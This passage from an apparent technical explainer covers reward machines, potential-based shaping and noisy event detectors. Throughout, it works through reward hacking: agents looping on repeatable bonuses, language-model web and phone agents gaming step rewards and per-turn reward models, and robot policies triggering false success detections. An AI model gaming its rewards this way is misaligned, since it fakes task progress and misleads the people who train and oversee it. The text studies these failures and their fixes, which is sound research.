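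Such a memory doesn't need a list of events, but the agent has to learn from the task reward what to store. If that reward comes only on delivery, the agent must first deliver coffee by chance before it can learn to store whether it has coffee. The memory is also a list of unlabeled numbers, so a designer can't read the current stage from it as they can from a machine state. A designer who knows the stages but not the best places to go can combine the two designs by giving the manager the machine state as an extra input. The manager still chooses the goals itself, but it can then set different ones at square 3 with and without coffee.

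## Bonuses for subgoals and how agents collect them without finishing

A bonus for fetching coffee helps the agent learn before its first delivery, but in the first corridor example it also made stepping on and off the coffee square the best policy. Whether that happens depends partly on how large the bonus is and how soon the agent can collect it again.

### A bonus the agent can collect again

Suppose each pick-up gives 0.3, a delivery gives 1 and ends the episode, and γ = 0.9. The office is ten steps from the coffee. The agent can also put the cup down and pick it up again, which takes four steps. Counting from the first pick-up, the returns are:

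Deliver: 0.3 + 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.649

Repeat the pick-up forever: 0.3 / (1 − 0.9⁴) ≈ 0.872

The best policy never delivers the coffee, even though a delivery is worth more than three pick-ups. Delivery becomes the better plan only if the bonus is below γ⁶(1 − γ⁴), which is about 0.18. With γ = 0.99, the limit falls to about 0.04, because later pick-ups count for nearly as much as early ones. Long tasks usually need a γ close to 1, so any repeatable bonus in them has to be especially small.

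Two well-known agents found loops like this. In Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), an agent had to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It got a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent playing CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. On average, it scored 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

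### Potential-based shaping

The bicycle agent profited because half of each circle earned a reward and the other half cost nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards that cancel out around any loop. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state. Each step from s to s′ then earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

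Over n steps, the discounted extra rewards are:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

Every discounted potential except the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the task ends in a state with potential 0, or never ends and the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change that amount, because it depends only on the starting state.

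The same holds from any later state. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the result, gives the proof for Q-values. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for the original Q-function turns it into the equation for the shaped one, so

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping lowers the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. This amount is the same for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

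In the coffee example, let the potential be 1/3 while the agent carries coffee and 0 otherwise. Picking up the coffee then gives 0.9 × 1/3 − 0 = 0.3, the same as the original bonus, but putting it down gives −1/3. If the agent puts the cup down on its next step and picks it up again three steps later, the discounted rewards are 0.3 for the first pick-up, −0.3 for the put-down and about 0.2 for the second pick-up. It loses that 0.2 the next time it puts the cup down. If it repeats the loop forever, the discounted rewards add up to exactly 0.

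An agent that delivers the cup also loses its 0.3 bonus, through a penalty of 1/30 on each of the nine steps it carries the cup and 1/3 on the step that ends the task. These penalties have a total discounted value of −0.3, so the agent's return is 0.349 for the delivery, the same as without the bonus.

Shaping can still speed up learning, because the first pick-up changes the agent's estimates long before any delivery. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s). A potential therefore works like an initial guess of each state's value, which experience can correct.

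### Potentials from machine states

A potential for "carrying coffee" needs a state that records whether the agent has coffee. Ng and colleagues had already recorded progress this way in a grid where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order. As Klassen explains, the state included the number n of subgoals completed, and one potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where t is a rough estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. If t is 50, each flag raises the potential by 10.

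With a reward machine, a program can compute the potentials. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine as a small decision process in which the agent can make any event happen in one step. The value of each machine state is then

v(u) = max over σ of [δᵣ(u, σ) + γv(δᵤ(u, σ))]

For the coffee machine with γ = 0.9, the value is 1 in u₁, which is one event away from the reward, and 0.9 in u₀. Toro Icarte and colleagues use the negative of these values as potentials, so Φ is −0.9 in u₀, −1.0 in u₁ and 0 in the terminal state. The resulting rewards are:

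| Transition | Task reward | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ → u₀, nothing happens | 0 | 0.09 |
| u₀ → u₁, coffee | 0 | 0 |
| u₀ → end, decoration | 0 | 0.9 |
| u₁ → u₁, nothing happens | 0 | 0.1 |
| u₁ → end, decoration | 0 | 1.0 |
| u₁ → end, office | 1 | 1.0 |

The encouragement to fetch coffee comes from the slightly higher reward per step afterwards. The table also gives a reward of 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration, which looks like a mistake. But every path from the start has the same discounted total of shaping rewards:

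- Breaking a decoration on the first step gives 0.9.
- Standing still forever gives 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9.
- Fetching and delivering coffee in the five-square corridor takes six steps and gives 0.09 + 0 + 0.1 × (0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) + 0.9⁵ = 0.9.

Only the delivery also earns the task reward, worth 0.59 after discounting, so it is still the best of the three.

The designer can't fix the odd-looking reward by giving the good ending a higher potential than the bad one, because the last potential in the sum would then differ between episodes and the difference would act as a real reward for one ending. The designer could reverse the sign of all the potentials, so that the agent would lose 0.09 or 0.1 per step for standing still and 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration. That would be closer to the suggestion in Klassen's slides to use a potential that approximates the true value of each state.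 The best policy is the same with either sign, but the agent's behaviour early in training may differ.

In the experiments by Toro Icarte and colleagues, shaping improved both plain Q-learning and CRM in the office and Minecraft-like grids. Besides guiding the agents towards the coffee, shaping may have helped by offsetting their high initial Q-values. Every Q-value started at 2, although a delivery is never worth more than 1. By Wiewiora's result, shaping in the coffee task was equivalent to starting the Q-values at 1.1 in u₀ and 1.0 in u₁, so the agents had less overestimation to correct.

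Shaping did not help in the continuous environments, and it made every method worse when agents learned all ten coloured-ball tasks. This may be because shaping is equivalent to changing the initial values, and a neural network's initial estimates are harder to control than a table's. These potentials also depend only on the machine state, so they are the same on every square and give the agent no direction within a stage.

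Option-based training also got worse in the office grid. Toro Icarte and colleagues are not certain why, and they report that the result reversed slightly in a few settings. If the options themselves train on the shaped reward, part of the reason may be that the shaping terms no longer cancel, because an option's updates stop when the machine changes state. An agent d steps from the coffee can then earn 0.9 by standing still forever, or 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9ᵈ⁻¹ by fetching the coffee and collecting the option's bonus of 1. Without shaping, the two returns are 0 and 0.9ᵈ⁻¹. Shaping would make the advantage of fetching the coffee a tenth as large, and so harder to learn.

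### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, state the definition of hackability mentioned earlier as a formal test. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

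J₁ is the return with the repeatable coffee bonus, and J₂ is the return from deliveries alone. Switching from delivering to repeating the pick-up raises J₁ from 0.649 to 0.872 but lowers J₂ from 0.349 to 0, so the pair is hackable. With potential-based shaping, the two returns differ by the same constant for every policy, so no change of policy can raise one and lower the other.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies contains all stationary policies (those that depend only on the current state), including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. A bonus that changes the ranking is therefore hackable, even if the best policy stays the same. Suppose the coffee bonus is 0.1, well below the limit of 0.18. Delivering in ten steps is now the best plan, but an agent that has only found a 16-step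 route gets 0.285 for delivering and 0.291 for repeating the pick-up. That agent can therefore raise its score by giving up on delivery, and may never find the shorter route.

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, observed something similar in a grid with an invisible path. The agent has to find the path by trial and error and remember it, because a wrong step sends the agent back. With a reward only for success, agents that each used one of five types of neural memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of attempts. Malegaonkar and colleagues then added a reward of less than 0.001 each time the agent returned to a tile it already knew. These rewards could total at most about 0.16, compared with 1 for success, so the best policy was unchanged. But the success rate fell to between 2% and 7%. A reward of 0.1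 for real progress along the path raised the success rate to between 26% and 75%. Each figure is an average of ten runs, and the drop occurred with all five types of memory.

The theorem is less discouraging for a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a small environment. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that chooses which of three equally important rooms to clean. If it is rewarded for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, this reward and the true reward form an unhackable pair. If it is rewarded only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A designer may therefore be able to leave some subgoals out of the reward, as long as the omitted subgoals together don't matter more than any single one that remains.

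Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward doesn't guarantee hacking, and that their definition is arguably too strict. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. It requires a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and the proxy is hackable if the best policy for it has a lower true return than the reference policy. If the reference policy sometimes delivers coffee and the correlation holds, the bonus of 0.3 would be hackable but not the bonus of 0.1, since only the larger bonus makes the best policy stop delivering. The definition covers only the best policy, so it wouldn't apply to a learner that gets stuck before reaching it.

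### Giving the bonus once

A reward machine can also give a bonus only once, but the machine for the coffee task needs an extra state to do this. If putting the cup down returned the machine to u₀, the agent could collect the bonus again. If the machine stayed in u₁, the agent could leave the cup behind and still get the reward of 1 at the office. The extra state records that the agent has had its bonus but no longer has coffee. Picking the cup up again returns the machine to u₁ with no reward.

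| Scheme | Repeat forever | Deliver |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 0.349 |
| 0.3 for every pick-up | 0.872 | 0.649 |
| 0.3 for the first pick-up | 0.3 | 0.649 |
| Potential of 1/3 while carrying coffee | 0 | 0.349 |

A one-time bonus can still distort the route. In the earlier example, coffee machine A was closer to the agent, but B made the whole trip shorter. With a one-time bonus of 0.3, B is still the better choice, but with a bonus above about 1.31, A is better. But if the bonuses in an episode can't add up to more than b, the best policy under the modified reward loses at most b of the task's own return. This limit is much higher for a repeatable bonus of the same size, because the total can grow with every repetition.

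Shaping avoids this distortion completely, but it can leave a learner with no credit for partial progress when an attempt fails. An agent that picks up the coffee and then breaks a decoration would keep a one-time bonus, but it loses the shaping reward when the episode ends. A learner that updates its estimates after every step can still benefit from the early reward, but one that compares only the total returns of whole attempts gets no help, because shaping adds the same amount to every return.

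### Milestones for language-model agents

The same trade-off arises in training language models to operate websites and phones, because these tasks often take many steps. An outcome reward depends only on whether the agent completed the task. A milestone reward gives credit for reaching specified intermediate points, while turn-level and process rewards score individual turns or steps, often with another model as the judge.

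In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) found that agents using Gemini-2.5-Pro got stuck partway in nearly half of their attempts at web tasks. They trained Gemma3-12B, a smaller open model, with milestone rewards and raised its success rate on the WebArena-Lite benchmark from 6.4% to 43.0%. The previous best open system, WebRL, had reached 38.4%. Neither comparison isolates the effect of milestones, because the first is between a trained model and an untrained one, and WebRL differs in more than its rewards.

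Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, provide a more direct comparison. They trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5-VL model, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to operate Android phones. The table gives success rates in percent on AndroidWorld, where they trained the agents, and on MobileMiniWob++, which was new to them:

| Training reward | AndroidWorld, 3B | AndroidWorld, 7B | MobileMiniWob++, 3B | MobileMiniWob++, 7B |
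|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.1 | 32.8 | 52.1 | 57.6 |
| Outcome | 26.7 | 39.7 | 55.6 | 51.1 |
| Process | 27.5 | 36.2 | 54.3 | 58.8 |
| Milestone | 31.0 | 44.0 | 57.6 | 61.1 |

Zheng and colleagues emphasise a gain of more than 10 points on AndroidWorld over the untrained models, but the gain over outcome rewards is 4.3 points for both model sizes. On the hardest tasks, the success rate was 9.5% with outcome rewards, 14.3% without training and 19.0% with milestones. These percentages match 2, 3 and 4 successes out of 21, so they are weak evidence.

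Intermediate rewards seem to matter more when a task needs more steps. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) studies agents that search for answers to questions and rewards each turn by the change in F1, a measure of how well the current answer matches the correct one. When the agents were rewarded only with the final F1 score, performance fell by an average of 3.91% on questions that need one search and 15.23% on those that need several. The per-turn reward has the same structure as potential-based shaping without discounting. If F1 goes from 0.2 to 0.6, then 0.5, then 0.8, the rewards are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3, which add up to the total improvement of 0.6, so an agent can't gain extra reward by making the answer worse and then repairing it.

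#### Gaming the steps

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, describes how models exploit separate rewards for the steps of a web task. As in the coffee loop, if filling in a field earns points by itself, the model learns to keep filling in fields and never submits the form.

An agent can also exploit a model that scores every turn. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a reward model scores each of the agent's replies in a simulated conversation, and the agent's reward is the average score. The agent still gamed the reward with some of the same tricks seen in training on single replies, such as stacking several questions together or offering the user a list of options. The paper's method finds such tricks during training and penalises them, which also appeared to work in conversations.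 But it can only penalise a trick after the agent has started using it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every added shaping reward is another thing the policy can exploit.

#### Fixes

Some methods prevent agents from collecting the same bonus repeatedly. *ERA* (2025) trains agents for simulated physical tasks and rewards each subgoal only the first time they achieve it. Zheng and colleagues keep an ordered list of milestones and a pointer to the next one. A step earns the milestone reward only if its description is similar enough to that milestone, and the pointer then moves on. This works like a reward machine with its states in a single chain, although the list comes from successful attempts and changes when the agent finds a better route. Zheng and colleagues also reduce the weight of the milestone rewards during training, so any distortion they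 cause should fade.

A cap on the total bonus can keep failed attempts from earning more than successful ones, but the agent may still gain by repeating rewarded actions. In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), success gives 1, failure gives −1, and each valid tool call adds 0.1, up to a maximum bonus of 1. Without the cap, a failed attempt with 25 calls would earn 1.5, more than the 1.3 for succeeding with three calls. With it, a failed attempt can't earn more than 0 from these two rewards, so success always earns more. But succeeding with ten calls earns 2.0, so the agent still has a reason to add unnecessary calls to a short solution.

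*HIPIF* (2026) uses penalties instead of bonuses. It penalises only steps that feedback from the environment clearly shows to be errors, partly to reduce the risk of reward hacking. An agent can't increase its reward by incurring penalties, but it also gets no positive signal for partial progress.

Potential-based shaping would in principle rule out profitable loops, but Wang and colleagues decided against its exact form because the true potentials are unknown in complex environments. The theorem holds for any potential that depends only on the state, so a poor estimate might make shaping less helpful but wouldn't make it unsafe. They present their milestones as an addition that doesn't bias the agent against the main goal, but without exact shaping they have no guarantee of this.

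*What Broke & Why* recommends making step rewards conditional on completing the real task. An agent that fills in fields forever then gets nothing, but so does one that fails on the last step, so the step rewards can no longer help a model that has yet to succeed. *MUA-RL* (2025) drops intermediate rewards and gives 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. This prevents the agent from earning rewards for correct formatting or tool syntax alone, and lets it solve the task in any way that works. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) found outcome rewards alone too sparse, because very few attempts succeeded. It also trains on single turns, with a reward of 1 only if a tool call matches the reference answer exactly, including every parameter. This reward is hard to game, but it gives nothing for a different call that would have worked just as well.

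## Event detectors that register a subgoal that was not achieved

A bonus that the agent can collect only once, and only in the right order, still depends on the program that decides whether the agent has reached the subgoal. In a reward machine, that program is the labelling function, and the machine does not check its output.

Suppose that, in the five-square corridor, the event detector misclassifies a brown lamp at square 4, next to the office, as a cup of coffee. When an agent starting at square 3 goes right, it passes the lamp, the machine moves to u₁, and the agent's next step earns the delivery reward. With γ = 0.9, this route has a return of 0.9 and a real delivery has a return of about 0.59, so a correct implementation of Q-learning will converge on walking past the lamp.

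No arrow leads from u₁ back to u₀, so later observations can't undo the mistake. In a longer task, every later reward would be for the wrong stage. A missed event often does less harm, because the agent can step off the coffee square and try again. But if the detector misses a broken decoration, the agent can still earn a reward it should have lost.

Small error rates add up over an episode. If a detector outputs a false event on 1% of steps, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. False detections can also make up a large share of all detections when the real event is rare. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of an office grid with coffee on 2 of its 108 squares, and a sensor that is right 99% of the time whether or not there is coffee. By Bayes' rule, when the sensor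 detects coffee, the probability that there is any is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

### Three ways to track the machine state

In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied agents that never observe the true events. Each agent instead has a detector that may be wrong, such as a sensor or a trained classifier. The true events still determine the reward during training, but after training the agent has only its observations and the detector's output.

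Li and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a partially observable decision process in which the machine state is hidden. They also prove that the choice of detector doesn't change the best achievable behaviour, because a detector only processes observations the agent already has. A good detector can still make that behaviour much easier to learn.

Their main example is a mining robot that gets a reward of 1 for digging up gold and taking it to the depot. Four cells on the far side of the grid contain gold. Two cells nearer the depot contain iron pyrite, which is worthless, and the robot can't reliably tell the two metals apart. It has only an estimate of the probability that each cell contains gold, which is 0.6 for one pyrite cell and 0.3 for the other. Li and colleagues compare three ways to use such estimates:

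- Trusting the detector. The agent treats an event as real if its probability is at least 0.5. One dig in the 0.6 cell therefore moves the machine to the state for "has gold".
- Independent belief updating. The agent keeps a probability b(u) for each machine state and updates it as if the detector's errors on different steps were independent.
- Prediction from history. A model, such as a recurrent neural network, takes the whole history and outputs a probability for each machine state.

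The update for independent beliefs is

b′(u) = Σ b(v) P(σ)

The sum runs over every pair of a previous machine state v and a set of events σ for which δᵤ(v, σ) = u, and P(σ) is the probability the detector assigns to σ.

Suppose the robot digs in the 0.3 cell. Its belief that it has gold rises to 0.3. A second dig in the same cell adds 0.3 of the remaining 0.7, which makes 0.51, and after k digs the belief is 1 − 0.7ᵏ:

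| Digs in the same cell | Belief with independent updating | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

The correct belief stays at 0.3 because either every dig in that cell produces gold or none does. The formula 1 − 0.7ᵏ would be right for digs in k different, independent cells. For the gold mine, Li and colleagues' history-based method updates the belief only on the first dig in each cell. This rule doesn't work for camera images, where no two observations are identical but many are similar enough to produce the same error.

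### What the agents did

Li and colleagues observed these behaviours in three of their four environments:

| Environment | Trusting the detector | Independent updating | Prediction from history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mine | Digs in the 0.6 pyrite cell, then goes to the depot | Digs in the same cells again and again | Digs in several different cells |
| Traffic light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
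| Kitchen | Goes in and does the chores | Stays outside the kitchen | Goes in and does the chores |

In the traffic-light task, the agent has to drive along a road to fetch a package and return home, where it receives a penalty if it ran a red light. Its camera faces forward, so it can't see the light when it reverses into the junction. The light is usually less likely to be red than not, so an agent that trusts its detector always assumes it didn't run a red light. With independent updating, the agent's belief includes the chance that it did, and it learns to wait.

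The ranking reverses in the kitchen task. The agent starts in the foyer and must make sure that three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a 1/3 chance of being done already, but the agent can't see which are done until it enters the kitchen. Independent updating treats every step in the foyer as a new 1/3 chance that each chore is done. After ten steps, the belief that a given chore is done is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.98, and the belief that all three are done is about 0.95. The correct probability that all three are done is (1/3)³, or about 0.04, however long the agent waits in the foyer. An agent that trusts its detector assumes that none of the chores are done. This assumption is often wrong, but it makes the agent go into the kitchen, where it can see what needs doing.

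In each case, the policy relied on a wrong estimate of the task's stage and didn't learn to correct for it. The reward in training came from the true events, so the robot earned nothing for delivering pyrite, nor did the cleaner for leaving a dirty kitchen. The driver saved time by reversing but was still penalized for running a red light.

A wrong estimate doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. In the fourth environment, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour and then enter a portal. Only the history-based method predicted the machine state accurately on recorded random trajectories, yet agents trained with any of the three methods learned to do the task well. The detector was least certain near the distance at which a pillar counts as reached, and Li and colleagues suggest that the agents avoided this uncertainty by driving closer to the pillar.

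In all four environments, the history-based agent learned about as fast and performed about as well as an agent with access to the true events. An agent that relied on memory without using the reward machine made little progress in any of them. However, outside the gold mine, the history-based models needed 2,000 episodes per environment labelled with the true machine states. In the traffic-light and kitchen tasks, Li and colleagues also kept training the models on data from the improving policy, so those two results don't show what happens when a policy reaches situations that a fixed detector has never encountered.

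### When the detector determines the reward

The same errors lead to reward hacking if the reward depends on the detector. Suppose the mining robot's reward at the depot equals its belief that it has gold, computed by independent updating. With γ = 0.9, and leaving out the walk to the depot, k digs in the 0.3 cell have a value of 0.9ᵏ(1 − 0.7ᵏ), which peaks at about 0.50 when k = 4. If a cell that certainly contains gold is three steps further away, walking there, digging once and coming back has a value of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. The best policy is therefore to dig four times in the 0.3 cell, which contains pyrite, rather than fetch the gold.

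Further training with the true reward could in principle correct this behaviour, because the robot would receive no reward at the depot, but training with the belief-based reward reinforces it.

### Learning machines from noisy events

Detector errors also corrupt the traces from which an agent infers a reward machine, and the learners described earlier need correct labels. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* introduced a method called Prob-IRM that allows for such errors. It works as follows:

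1. The program uses Bayes' rule to turn each sensor reading into a probability that the event occurred.
2. It samples several possible traces from each recorded episode. An event with a probability of 0.9 appears in about nine samples out of ten.
3. ILASP, the logic-based learner described earlier, looks for the machine with the lowest score. The score is the length of the machine's rules plus a penalty for each sampled trace that the machine gets wrong. Traces that turn up often have larger penalties, so ILASP can ignore a rare one that is probably noise.
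4. The agent trains with this machine and keeps independently updated beliefs about its state. If the final beliefs match the actual outcomes of the episodes poorly on average, ILASP learns a new machine.

For the last step, the program needs error-free information about whether each episode succeeded, failed or remained incomplete. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could provide it.

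The 2024 experiments used the office grid, where the tasks were delivering coffee, delivering coffee and mail, and visiting squares A to D. The noise levels were set by the probability that a detection was correct, which was 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. Even a sensor with 98% accuracy can match the noisiest setting, because it produces about as many false detections as true ones if coffee is on 2 of 108 squares.

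When only the sensor for the first subgoal was noisy (or the sensors for both coffee and mail, when the agent could fetch either first), agents often did as well as those with hand-written machines, after a similar number of episodes. The exceptions were the noisiest version of the coffee-and-mail task and the two noisiest versions of the A-to-D task. When all the sensors for the coffee task were noisy, the practical limit was about 0.75, and runs at 0.5 didn't finish within 24 hours.

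Parac and colleagues later combined the method with neural-network policies and added the continuous box of coloured balls. They tested it without noise and at levels of 0.9 and 0.8, comparing it with a hand-written machine with beliefs, a method that learns a machine but assumes perfect labels, and a recurrent network with no machine. Each office experiment used five sets of ten random maps, and each coloured-ball experiment used five random seeds.

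With noise in the first subgoal's sensor, Prob-IRM solved the coffee and coffee-and-mail tasks at every noise level. It performed about as well as the hand-written reward machine but took longer to converge. It solved the A-to-D task at 0.9 but did worse at 0.8 because of one difficult seed. The learner that assumes perfect labels did well on all three tasks without noise and much worse with it. The recurrent network didn't reliably solve any of them. In the box of balls, Prob-IRM solved all three tasks at every noise level, including touching four colours in order.

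At a noise level of 0.8, agents did well on sequences of up to three locations, began to struggle at four and did very badly at five. If every sensor is that noisy, the probability that a sampled trace contains all five correctly detected visits is only 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and the trace may also contain false events. ILASP therefore has few clean examples of success. Its search is also slower, taking an average of 27% of the total running time in the A-to-D task at 0.8, compared with less than 2% at 0.9.

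Noise from real classifiers was harder to handle than simulated noise. Parac and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on 1,000 random episodes of the coffee task and used them as sensors. Their average F1 scores, which account for both missed and false detections, were 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. Neither the learned machines nor the hand-written one led to optimal performance, although the learned machines did only slightly worse than the hand-written one.

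When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned machines did better than the hand-written one. With the hand-written machine, small probabilities of false coffee and office events gradually added up to a belief that the task was complete, which could end the episode early. This belief grew more slowly in the learned machine.

Letting ILASP ignore some traces can also make it leave out a real way of completing the task. In a small example by Parac and colleagues, visiting either A or B completes the task. Each arrow in the machine carries a penalty of 6, and the penalties for ignoring the two kinds of success total 10. If the agent visits each square equally often, ignoring one kind carries a penalty of only 5, so ILASP leaves out its arrow. As the mix of visits changes, the learner could switch back and forth between a machine for A and one for B. Parac and colleagues consider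 endless switching unlikely in practice, because the number of new traces needed for a switch grows exponentially.

Prob-IRM also computes the policy's training reward from beliefs. For a task that gives 1 for success and −1 for failure, the reward for a step is

r = [b′(success) − b(success)] − [b′(failure) − b(failure)]

where b and b′ are the beliefs before and after the step. This creates the same incentive as in the mining example, because an agent can earn reward by raising a false belief. Parac and colleagues acknowledge that their update counts repeated readings as new evidence. If the agent stays on a square where the sensor detects coffee, its belief rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96 without any new information. They report that this had little practical effect in their experiments.

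### Vision-language models as detectors

A sensor with a fixed error rate is a simple model of a detector. Robotics researchers also use vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to judge whether a robot has succeeded. The method in *RM-VLM* uses one as the labelling function for a reward machine. When it updates the belief over machine states, it accounts for how often the model correctly detects each event and how often it falsely reports that event. It also uses a prior over which events can be true together. For example, such a prior could encode that a robot with one gripper can't be holding both the red box and the green box.

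Error rates from one setting may not apply in another. *FailBench* (2026) notes that benchmarks for failure detectors usually cover one robot, one family of tasks and one definition of failure, and that most contain artificial failures, such as altered demonstrations. It combines 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources and compares 13 detectors to show how much a detector's score varies between sources. *FailBench* also describes detectors that trade some accuracy for speed so they can work while the robot is still moving. Using a reward machine involves the same kind of trade-off, because it must receive each event in time to change the agent's next action.

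A policy trained on the detector's output can also learn to cause false detections. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a simulated agent on a task called Assemble-Nut, with a vision-language model as the only source of reward. The model's reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. The model often signalled success too early, and the agent learned to produce the situations that triggered these false signals. This is reward hacking, unlike the failures in Li and colleagues' experiments, because the false detections themselves earned the reward. As a remedy, the paper proposes using demonstrations of the task to improve the model's prompt.

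*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) reports that when robot policies were trained on visual rewards in the *CriticHack* (2026) experiments, failures involving the wrong object rose alongside the success rate. The success rate alone would not have revealed this change.

*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* studies how learning changes the states that a success detector has to classify. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts 5% of attempts in which the robot drops the object and 50% of attempts in which it picks up the wrong one. Early in training, 100 attempts might include 30 successes, 60 drops and 10 wrong objects, and the detector would accept an average of 8 of the 70 failures, or 11%. Later, there might be 70 successes, 10 drops and 20 wrong objects, and the same detector would accept an average of 10.5 of the 30 failures, or 35%. Its error rate on each type of failure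 hasn't changed, but the policy has eliminated most of the drops, which the detector usually recognised.

### Comparing the remedies

Calibrated beliefs are the easiest remedy to apply, because the designer needs only the detector's error rates. The agent can then respond to uncertainty, as the driver did by waiting for green. But the usual update treats repeated errors as independent, which caused the failures in the gold mine and the kitchen. The measured error rates can also go out of date during training. In the robot example, the detector accepted about one failure in nine at the start and about one in three later.

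Prediction from history handles repeated errors better, because the model can learn that ten steps in the foyer provide no more evidence than one. But someone has to supply the true machine states for many episodes of that particular task, and Li and colleagues warn that some transitions may be too rare for the model to learn. If the model's output also determines the reward, the agent can still exploit any remaining errors.

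A third option is to require an independent check before the machine advances. For example, the machine could move to u₁ only if a camera detects coffee and a scale detects the weight of a full cup. If each sensor has a 5% chance of a false detection and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 0.25% of the time. However, the machine also misses more real events. If each sensor detects 90% of real pick-ups, both detect only 81%.

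The benefit of a second check depends on its errors being independent of the first's. Asking the same model about the same image again will probably repeat any error. Two different models may also share a weakness, such as failing to notice that the robot has the wrong object. *CriticHack* tests a frozen verifier, a separate checking model that stays fixed while the policy trains. This prevents the verifier's standard from drifting along with the policy, but if its verdict affects the reward, the policy can still learn to produce states that the verifier wrongly accepts.

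Checking every event may be impractical, especially if a person has to do it. A single check at the end can prevent an unearned final reward if it tests the right condition. In the corridor with the lamp, the check has to confirm that the agent has brought coffee. Confirming only that the agent has reached the office would not reveal the error, because the agent really is there.

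## Conflicts of incentive between levels

A hierarchy can fail at its task even if the event detector never makes a mistake. Each level learns from its own reward, so one level can earn a high reward while lowering another's. For example, a worker may reach exactly the goal its manager set but cause damage on the way.

### Workers that ignore side effects

Under full reward hiding, the manager gets the task reward and the worker gets only the reward for its goal. For example, suppose that breaking a decoration in an office reduces the task reward by 0.5 but doesn't end the episode. The manager sends the worker to the coffee square, with a reward of 1 for arriving. The direct route takes four steps and breaks a decoration on the second, while the way round takes six steps and breaks nothing. With γ = 0.9, the worker's return is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 for the direct route and 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 for the way round,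 so it learns to take the direct route. The penalty reduces only the manager's return, and the manager can avoid it only by finding intermediate goals that lead the worker round the decoration.

Mixing some task reward into the worker's reward can change its choice. If the worker maximises its goal reward plus α times the task reward, the breakage lowers its return by 0.45α, because it happens on the second step. The worker then prefers the way round once α is above about 0.31. However, as in FeUdal Networks, the worker may also disobey a command when another course brings more task reward.

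A designer can also keep the task reward hidden from the worker and add only the side effect to the worker's reward. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning by Reading Manuals* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared workers with and without this addition. In its game, the manager reads a manual to work out which item to pick up and which monster to attack with it, and the worker moves to each target on a grid. Monsters move after the agent in every round, so one can kill the agent just after it reaches its target.

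A worker whose reward depended only on reaching a target walked straight up to items with a monster beside them. It won about 66% of games on a 6-by-6 grid and 76% on a 10-by-10 grid. Workers that also had to stay alive tended to wait until the monster had moved away, and they won about 85% and 96%. The first reward ignored a side effect, the agent's death, and this lowered the win rate by about 20 percentage points.

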